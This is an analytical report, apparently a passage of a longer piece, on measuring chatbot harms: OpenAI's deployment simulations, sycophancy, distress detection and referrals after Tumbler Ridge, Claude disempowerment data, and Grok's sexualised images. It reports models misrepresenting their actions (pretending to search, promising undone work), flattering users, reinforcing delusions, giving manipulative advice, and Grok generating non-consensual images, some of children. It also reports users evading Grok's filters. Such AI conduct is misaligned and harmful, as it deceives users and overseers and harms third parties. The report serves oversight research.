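| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are very accurate, but the last is wrong by a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. However, it had the lower error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, and these large changes are the ones developers most need to know about.

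OpenAI's summary also makes these forecasts sound more predictive than they were. The team registered its first set in early March, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 was released, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so the test was still blind, but OpenAI could not have used the new forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

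Sycophancy is not one of the 20 categories. The two closest are emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions. The simulation forecast that the rates of both would fall slightly, but both rose. Emotional reliance rose to about two and a half times its previous rate, which is almost certainly not due to chance, though the rise in reinforced delusions is based on so few cases that it could be. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce.

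Replaying conversations may also understate sycophancy in particular, because each conversation contains the old model's earlier replies. If those were candid, they may encourage the new model to be candid too, whereas in real use it would have flattered the user from the start. In early experiments the researchers gained little from simulating several turns, but they did not measure sycophancy.

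I think a replay would probably have stopped the April 2025 update if somebody had written a grader for sycophancy. Suppose the old model flattered users in 5% of replies and the update doubled this to 10%. With 1,000 replayed conversations for each version, the difference would be more than four standard errors, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. The method is weak on rare failures, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything less common than one message in 200,000, but this failure was common enough for millions of people to notice it over a weekend. Without the grader, the outcome would have depended on the audit for unknown problems. That audit has had one success, when it was run in retrospect and found the calculator trick, which first appeared in GPT-5.1.

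A bank could use a small version of this when its supplier replaces the chatbot's model. It would need permission to reuse customers' conversations and would have to collect the old model's replies before the supplier switches that model off.

Outside researchers can try something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a large difference between two models, and the method doesn't depend on a company's willingness to publish.

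### Looking for flattery after release

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches real conversations for failures that nobody predicted. A model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then works out whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to include a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

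This search works well for many faults, such as when a user grew frustrated because ChatGPT had promised for hours to finish work that it wasn't doing. But it is a poor way to find sycophancy, because people tend to feel better when a chatbot flatters them. In another of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT gave a user increasingly manipulative advice on how to make a girl cry. The search found the conversation only because the user became anxious while waiting for her to reply. If she had replied at once, the conversation might have looked like a success.

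Researchers outside the companies have measured sycophancy in a range of models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related benchmark from Cheng's group, described moral conflicts to models from each side in turn and found that in 48% of cases they told both parties they were in the right. These percentages come from 2025 models and may be out of date, but they show that sycophancy was not confined to the GPT-4o update.

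The first of these papers also tested the effect on users in two experiments with about 1,600 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again, all of which would have counted in the model's favour in OpenAI's A/B test.

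### Do users want to be agreed with?

Some users objected loudly in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced the older models in ChatGPT. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, describes a swift backlash from people who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that even users without AI-related delusions can form powerful bonds with a model, and that companies should give them months of notice before removing one.

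The objection to measuring sycophancy is that a company that overrules its users' ratings substitutes its own taste for theirs. Adults choose encouraging friends and gentle doctors, and it isn't obvious why they shouldn't choose an encouraging chatbot. This objection has some merit, because a grader that penalized all warmth would make the product worse, and someone who asks for comfort after a bereavement isn't asking for a critique.

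OpenAI responded that a single default could not suit everyone and that users would be able to choose from several personalities. It has also continued to promote ChatGPT's warmth. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* quotes its aim of "keeping the warmth and personality that makes ChatGPT enjoyable to use", and 9to5Mac reports a later update to the same model that OpenAI called "much more fun to talk to".

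Letting users choose a chatbot's personality settles the question of tone, but I doubt that it settles much else. The bank's chatbot can be as friendly as the customer likes while telling her that she can't afford the car. If she asked whether she can afford it, she presumably wants to know, even if she would rate the honest answer lower. The user also isn't always the only person affected. The girl in Sheahan's example couldn't rate the responses, and neither could the friends and partners with whom users were in conflict in Cheng's experiments.

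The case is harder when a user knowingly prefers to be told she is right. A developer can respect that preference more easily in a companion app than in a product that also answers questions about money and medicine. In both, the developer has to measure agreement separately from satisfaction to know which of the two it has increased.

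## Users in distress: what OpenAI measured and when it alerts others

Some people write to ChatGPT when they are suicidal, losing touch with reality or relying on it more than on anyone they know. A company that looks for these people in its traffic has to decide whether to change how the chatbot replies to them, alert a relative or call the police. A mistake does more damage with each of these steps than with the one before.

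### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The percentages below are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of the share of its users who show such signs, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number given in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

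| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the rows can't be added up. In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

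OpenAI based the estimates on written guides that describe what a sensitive conversation looks like and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI's systems searched real traffic for matching conversations. The company said the results were initial and might change materially.

That warning matters because, when a condition is this rare, a small error in the detector can greatly distort its estimated rate. For example, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% flags 90% of the users who show the signs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it flags 11,335 users in a million, the correction formula for imperfect graders gives a true rate of 0.15%. With the same number of flags, the formula gives 0.26% if the specificity is actually 99.1%, and 0.04% if it is 98.9%. OpenAI's account doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity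 of its own detector, so its estimates are best read as orders of magnitude.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses to serious mental health situations and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is moderate agreement at best. These figures measure agreement about ChatGPT's replies. The weekly estimates depend on identifying users in distress, and OpenAI published no figure for how often clinicians agree on that.

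The same clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated test for psychosis and similar emergencies shows a much larger gain, from 27% of responses meeting its standard to 92%, but over an earlier version of GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o. OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to grade it, so the clinicians' result is probably safer to rely on.

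OpenAI does not appear to have updated the weekly shares since. The rates it later published with its deployment simulations count bad replies, such as those that encourage emotional reliance, and don't show how many users are in distress.

### Why most flags are wrong

The detector described above is accurate by most standards, but most of the people it flags are not suicidal. In a million users, 1,500 show signs of suicidal planning. The detector finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. The share of flags that are right is therefore

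1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The cause is the base rate, which is how common the condition is among everyone screened. Lenders seldom face this problem so severely. About 40% of new accounts go bad among borrowers with the lowest FICO scores, so an equally accurate test of those borrowers would be right about 98% of the time when it predicted a default.

A better specificity helps a great deal:

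| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

The table holds sensitivity at 90%, which is optimistic. Developers usually improve specificity by requiring stronger evidence before the detector flags anyone, which causes the detector to miss more of the people who hint at what they mean. OpenAI describes this trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

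The obvious remedy is to have people review the flags, which would be much easier for a small deployer than for ChatGPT. With 800 million users, the 99% detector would produce about 9 million flags a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. If a bank's chatbot served 20,000 customers a week and they resembled ChatGPT's users, it would produce about 227 flags, which one employee could read in half a week.

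Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirmed 80% of the true flags and dismissed 95% of the false ones, they would pass on 1,080 people who had shown signs of planning suicide and 499 who hadn't, so almost a third of the confirmed cases would be wrong. Across 800 million users, calling the police about every confirmed case would send officers to about 400,000 people a week who had shown no such signs. Even a correct flag shows only what someone wrote, and many people who write about suicide will not attempt it that week.

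The strength of evidence required should depend on the action. ChatGPT can suggest a helpline on weak evidence, because a user who didn't need it loses only a few seconds. Calling a relative should require stronger evidence, and sending the police should require much stronger evidence still.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the secondary school, where police found her dead. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

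Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection had found the account and linked it to the "furtherance of violent activities". CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, says the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees then reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them.

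OpenAI gave its reasons in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, writes in the letter that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. When the police released the killer's name, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

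OpenAI can't call the police about every flag because of the base-rate problem. If one user in a million were planning an attack, a detector as accurate as the one above would raise about 11,000 flags for each real attacker it found. That is a weaker defence here, because software and people had already narrowed the search to this account and a dozen employees had looked at it. To judge OpenAI's decision, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts it banned that summer. If there were ten, the company should probably have reported them all, but picking this one out of 10,000 would have been much harder.

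Requiring "imminent" planning was a separate problem. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so such a rule could have excluded the account even if OpenAI had read every intention in it correctly. The ban ended a breach of OpenAI's rules, but it also removed the one place where the company was watching her, and OpenAI imposed it without alerting anyone who could check on her.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, says OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent and would have broken no American one. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page complaint that covers the chats in much more detail, but those details are allegations. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that, according to British Columbia's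 attorney general, the company has refused to give the province the chat history. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI and the investigation can judge how alarming the ChatGPT account looked in June 2025.

### The rules since the shooting

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals some months earlier. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

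The letter does not mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI had cleared under the old criteria. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Canada's AI minister soon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. This is a sensible request that any organisation could copy. For example, when a bank changes its definition of a serious chatbot fault, it can apply the new definition to old complaints.

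By May 2026 OpenAI had published rules for several situations, mainly in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

| Situation | Who hears about it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult at serious risk of self-harm, with a trusted contact | One adult whom the user has chosen | Reviewers confirm the concern; the alert contains no chat details |
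| Adult at serious risk of self-harm, without one | OpenAI describes no outside alert | ChatGPT suggests helplines or emergency services |
| Teenager in acute distress, with a linked parental account | A parent | Reviewers confirm the signs; parents can't read the chats |
| Imminent and credible risk to other people | The police | A deeper investigation after the first human review |

The trusted contact must accept the role in advance. When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT notifies the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. That is fast for a company with so many users, but it could be too slow in an emergency. A bigger limitation is that the people most at risk may have nobody to nominate or may never open the settings.

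A false alarm here leads to a worried phone call from a friend, so alerting a friend suits an uncertain detector much better than sending the police would. OpenAI has not published how many users have enrolled or how many alerts turned out to be justified.

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. The total is about one referral for every four million weekly users, so the threshold is still high. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that we can't tell from the total whether OpenAI reports more than it used to, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

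In the same announcement, OpenAI restricts what ChatGPT will explain about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or purpose. It also plans for ChatGPT to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. Ending a chat has the same weakness as banning an account, because the person can continue somewhere that nobody is monitoring.

### The lawsuits

Families affected by the shooting had sued OpenAI in California by July, according to AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). British Columbia sued in September. Other suits concern harm to users themselves. In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven such suits on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. The groups alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's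 *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise the complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They accuse the company of using flattery and imitations of human emotion to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

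Four private suits were filed the same day, and Florida had sued in June. Texas sued on 23 October (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The number of states suing shows how much political attention the subject now gets, but it adds less evidence than it seems to, because the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages.

OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on policies for all AI companies. A California court has combined the private mental health cases into one proceeding, and OpenAI says it will act with care, transparency and respect in those cases.

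Courts will have to decide whether ChatGPT caused a user's suicide, and a list of deaths among users can't show that it did. If the weekly estimates are right, more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning while using ChatGPT, and some of them will die by suicide whatever it tells them. Chat logs are better evidence because they record whether the chatbot discouraged a particular person or helped with a plan.

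Litigation may also discourage companies from monitoring users for distress. A plaintiff can use a measured rate of distress, or a record that an employee wanted to call the police, to help show that a company knew about a danger. A company that never monitored has no such records. Unless courts or legislators also penalise companies for failing to monitor, a cautious legal department could reasonably prefer to do less of it.

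### Harm that builds up over many conversations

A single suicidal message can be alarming, but a delusion usually takes longer to develop. Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of gradual harm, which they call disempowerment, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could lead the user to form false beliefs, adopt someone else's moral judgments, or act in ways that don't fit their own values.

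The researchers first used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations from none to severe. It also rated conditions that might make the harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to the chatbot. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of grouped conversations instead of the raw text.

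About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of the traffic, so a company that reported only the overall average would hide how much more common the problem was in subjects such as relationships.

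In one group of conversations, users came to believe that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude usually agreed with what users already suspected and rarely invented claims outright. In most of the groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

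Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In about 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Users who regretted sending a message tended to rate the conversation badly, but those who had adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they still believed it. As with the withdrawn GPT-4o update, users gave better ratings when they couldn't see the fault.

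These rates are rough, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a rating that close could still mistake moderate for severe or the reverse, and the headline figures depend on that distinction. In a separate sample of rated conversations, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect changes in the models, a change in who gives ratings, or people becoming more willing to confide.

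The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could miss harm that builds up slowly across many conversations. For example, a user might talk to Claude every night for a month about a colleague she distrusts. If each conversation contains only a little unwarranted agreement, a grader could rate all thirty as mild, even though she ends the month certain of a plot. Detecting this would require following the same user over time.

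In its April rules, OpenAI says that a message that looks harmless alone may be worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. The following month it described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make everyday replies worse, but it doesn't show how many people in danger they help to find. With the summaries, OpenAI also carries information about a user's worst moments from one conversation into the next.

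### A duty to warn, and its price

In many US states, a therapist who learns that a patient intends to attack an identifiable person must take steps to protect that person. The Tumbler Ridge shooting raises the question of why a chatbot company should have less responsibility. British Columbia's attorney general wants Canada's Criminal Code changed to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The federal AI minister has also raised the possibility of a law requiring companies to report to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* quotes him as believing in innovation, "but not at the expense of safety".

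The comparison with therapists is only partly convincing. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. OpenAI often has to judge a stranger from text that may be fiction, a joke or something written in a passing mood. If a law punished companies for each missed attacker but not for false reports, they would send the police nearly everything, and officers would have to sort through the many false flags that reviewers handle now.

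A reporting duty works better where what must be reported is easy to recognise. US law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Software can match many such images against files investigators have already identified, but there is no comparable way to tell whether a teenager's story about a shooting should be reported.

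The other objection is about privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users proposed a class action in September 2026, alleging that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without consent. The suit comes while others are accusing OpenAI of reporting too little. The Logic quotes a Conservative politician in Canada who said people shouldn't have to give up civil liberties, particularly on speech, to be safe online.

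Monitoring could also drive away the people it is meant to help. In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning. If fear of a police visit led a fifth of those 1,500 to stop mentioning it, 300 people would never see a helpline number, twice as many as the detector misses. The one-fifth figure is invented, and there seems to be no good measurement of the real one, although it matters more to the argument than almost anything else. A developer could get some evidence by announcing a new alert in one country first and comparing the change in how often people there mention suicide with the trend elsewhere.

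On present evidence, the case for telling the police is much stronger for threats to others than for self-harm. The possible victims of an attack haven't agreed to the risk and can't protect themselves, while someone who is suicidal may get more help from a friend they chose than from a police officer. OpenAI's current rules roughly follow this division. But the company sets the threshold alone, and nobody outside can check how well it works. Its regular safety reports, due to begin in early 2027, would allow such a check only if they gave the number of accounts that reviewers examined for violence, the number they referred to the police, and the number that the police then considered a real threat.

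## Sexualised images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X, many of them of real women and some of children. Journalists and researchers could count these images because they were public, unlike ChatGPT's conversations.

### One reply under somebody's photo

xAI owns X and has run a Grok account there since December 2024. Anyone who mentions the account in a thread gets an answer that other readers can see. In December 2025 xAI added image editing, so a user could reply to a stranger's photo, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and see the altered picture appear under her own post.

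Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok saved abusers a lot of work. Previously they had to find a "nudifier" app or model, upload a photo, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. On X, one request to Grok did all of that. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under another person's post.

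The earliest known warnings came from outside xAI. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI content, refers in its *Follow-Up* (2026) to an analysis it had published the week before, around the end of December. The Grok account also posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls that Grok had made on 28 December, but the apology was itself generated, so it doesn't show that anyone at xAI had noticed the problem.

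In the nine days after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Even a simple alert on the number of images per day would have caught a fourteenfold rise. On 6 January, X's head of product posted that four days that month had brought the highest engagement in X's history, but he didn't mention the images. As with the GPT-4o update, a figure the company treated as a sign of success rose along with the harm.

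xAI had few people to look into it. Internal documents reported in the press put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

### How many pictures

Outsiders produced four estimates. Bouchaud, working for the European non-profit AI Forensics, used a Google Gemini model to classify 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and a second to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used AI to help classify a random sample. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

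| Source | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% |
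| Oh | One day in early January | Not stated | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

Conger and colleagues applied their 41% to the 4.4 million images posted in nine days, which gives 1.8 million. The Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows how it scaled them up to a total of 4.6 million:

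12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. A random sample of 20,000 estimates a 65% share to within about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images. The definitions matter much more, because the Center included men and children and counted ordinary swimwear. It also did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so a picture like Musk's would have counted. Oh's figure is about 160,000 images a day, close to the 200,000 a day implied by Conger and colleagues' estimate. The lower total is therefore safer to quote for sexualised images of women, though it doesn't measure consent either.

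The estimate for children is much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and this doesn't account for mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is the central estimate, not a minimum. Bouchaud's smaller check confirms that the problem was real. Among images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, it found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, and some of the children Grok depicted looked under five.

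### What xAI changed, and what still got through

X first seems to have limited certain prompts. By 6 January Copyleaks found that users were getting around this with modified or indirect wording.

On 8 January, X restricted image creation through the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) argues that X made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

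On 14 January X announced that nobody could use the Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked such edits worldwide, but blocked new images of this kind only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

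In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that fall came before the announcement, so the paywall or an unannounced filter probably caused it.

The best evidence on what remained comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. Qwen3.5, an open model, flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 requests in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

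That rate can't be compared with the 53% or 65% from January, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with both an explicit request and a sexualised result. It may also be too low. Of the 47,398 conversations that the model cleared, people reviewed only about 100, in a validation sample, and the published accuracy figures imply that the model missed about one case among them. If 1% of all the cleared conversations were missed cases, there would be about 470 more cases, for a rate of about 4%. One miss is very weak evidence, so the true rate could be well above or below that.

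The abuse was concentrated among a few users. Nine accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56%. Banning repeat offenders would have removed much of the remaining abuse, at least until they opened new accounts.

The January restrictions never covered Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics found on 20 January that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals, and described the standalone product's pictures and videos as vastly more explicit than those on X. Some months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem persisted. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

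xAI and X didn't answer the New York Times's questions. In its January statement X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk put the responsibility on users, writing on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for the outputs. When Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation, Musk replied that Britain wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

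### Catching the picture before or after it appears

A prompt filter checks the request before the model generates an image. Blocking "undress" or "bikini" is easy and stops the users who make the least effort, but many of the requests that Fontana and colleagues collected contain no such word. Some asked Grok to undo two buttons or make a dress transparent. In 28% of cases, users asked for a specific costume, typically by attaching a photo of it for Grok to transfer to the target, so the sexual content was in that second photo. Only 5% asked for swimwear, perhaps because X had just blocked the obvious wording.

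An image classifier can check the finished picture, but one that looks for nudity will not flag a woman in a bunny suit. It also cannot distinguish a swimwear advert from a colleague's holiday photo that someone has edited. To do that, the software has to compare the uploaded picture with the generated one.

Fontana and colleagues used Qwen3.5 for this comparison. If xAI had run the same check before posting and blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all 1,526 confirmed cases. It would also have wrongly blocked 1,117 of the other 48,515 conversations, or 2.3%. About 58% of the flags were correct, compared with 12% for the suicide detector in the earlier example, mainly because the base rate was much higher. A false alarm also does little harm here, since the user only loses a picture. But running a large model on every image is expensive, and users would look for ways around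 the check.

A classifier cannot determine whether the person shown in an image consented to it. The three researchers who checked the validation sample sometimes disagreed even about whether a picture showed a real person or counted as intimate. But a company can refuse every edit that sexualises a real person, whoever asks. Fewer than 4% of the confirmed cases came from users who presented themselves as the subject, so this rule would rarely stop someone from editing their own photo.

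Hash matching, which platforms have long used against abuse images, would have caught almost none of Grok's images when they first appeared. Software reduces an image to a short code, the hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators or victims have already identified. X checks uploads against lists of these hashes, including one from StopNCII.org, a service for people whose intimate pictures have spread online. But Grok made a new picture for each request, so the picture's hash was not yet on any list. Hash matching helps only after someone has reported an image, when other users try to post it again.

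User reports also come after publication, and they depend on the victim seeing the image. Many women saw the images because they appeared under the women's own posts, and on 5 January one replied "Immediately delete this". But Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which images reported as non-consensual nudity were still online three weeks later, while those reported for copyright were removed quickly.

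We know so much about Grok mainly because its images were public. Tweet Binder, an analytics company, could supply the total for the New York Times, and Fontana and colleagues could sample Grok's replies several times a day. X had refused their formal request for data, so they used ten accounts created for the purpose, which probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems.

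If the images had been made in a private app, outsiders could not have counted them, taken a random sample or seen that the new restrictions left gaps. A victim might never have learned that a picture existed unless somebody sent it to her. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with the standalone Grok app, and the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sex. But the conversations that outsiders can find may differ greatly from the rest, so only xAI could measure the rate for the app as a whole.

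### Hosting a picture and making one

Social networks have carried sexual deepfakes for years, but users made them elsewhere. The platform stored the files and used a recommender system, a predictive model that scores posts by how likely people are to engage with them, to choose who saw them. Monitoring therefore meant finding bad material among users' uploads. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reflects this by exempting a platform from liability for a user's illegal post if it removes the post promptly once somebody reports it.

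xAI had much more to go on than a host usually does. It had the request, the original photo and the edited result before anyone else saw the picture, and it could simply decline to produce it. A host that receives an uploaded deepfake may have no idea that the original showed a woman in a winter coat.

xAI shares responsibility with the users who chose the victims and typed the requests. Its strongest defence is that people also choose what to do with photo-editing software, but AI Forensics stresses that plain requests to Grok worked without any tricks, so the misuse was foreseeable. Photo-editing software also takes skill and time, which used to limit how many such images people made. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's 1.8 million images far exceed that number, although the comparison is loose because videos take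 more work than edited photos.

### Regulators, from January to the EU ban

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over explicit deepfakes of her.

In the UK, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot's images if users can share them on the service or if the chatbot searches the internet to make them. The Act also requires age checks for pornography. Most other images that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one conversation fall outside the Act. According to AI Forensics, the DSA has a similar gap, so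 platform law barely covered the standalone Grok, which was also the version that outsiders could observe least.

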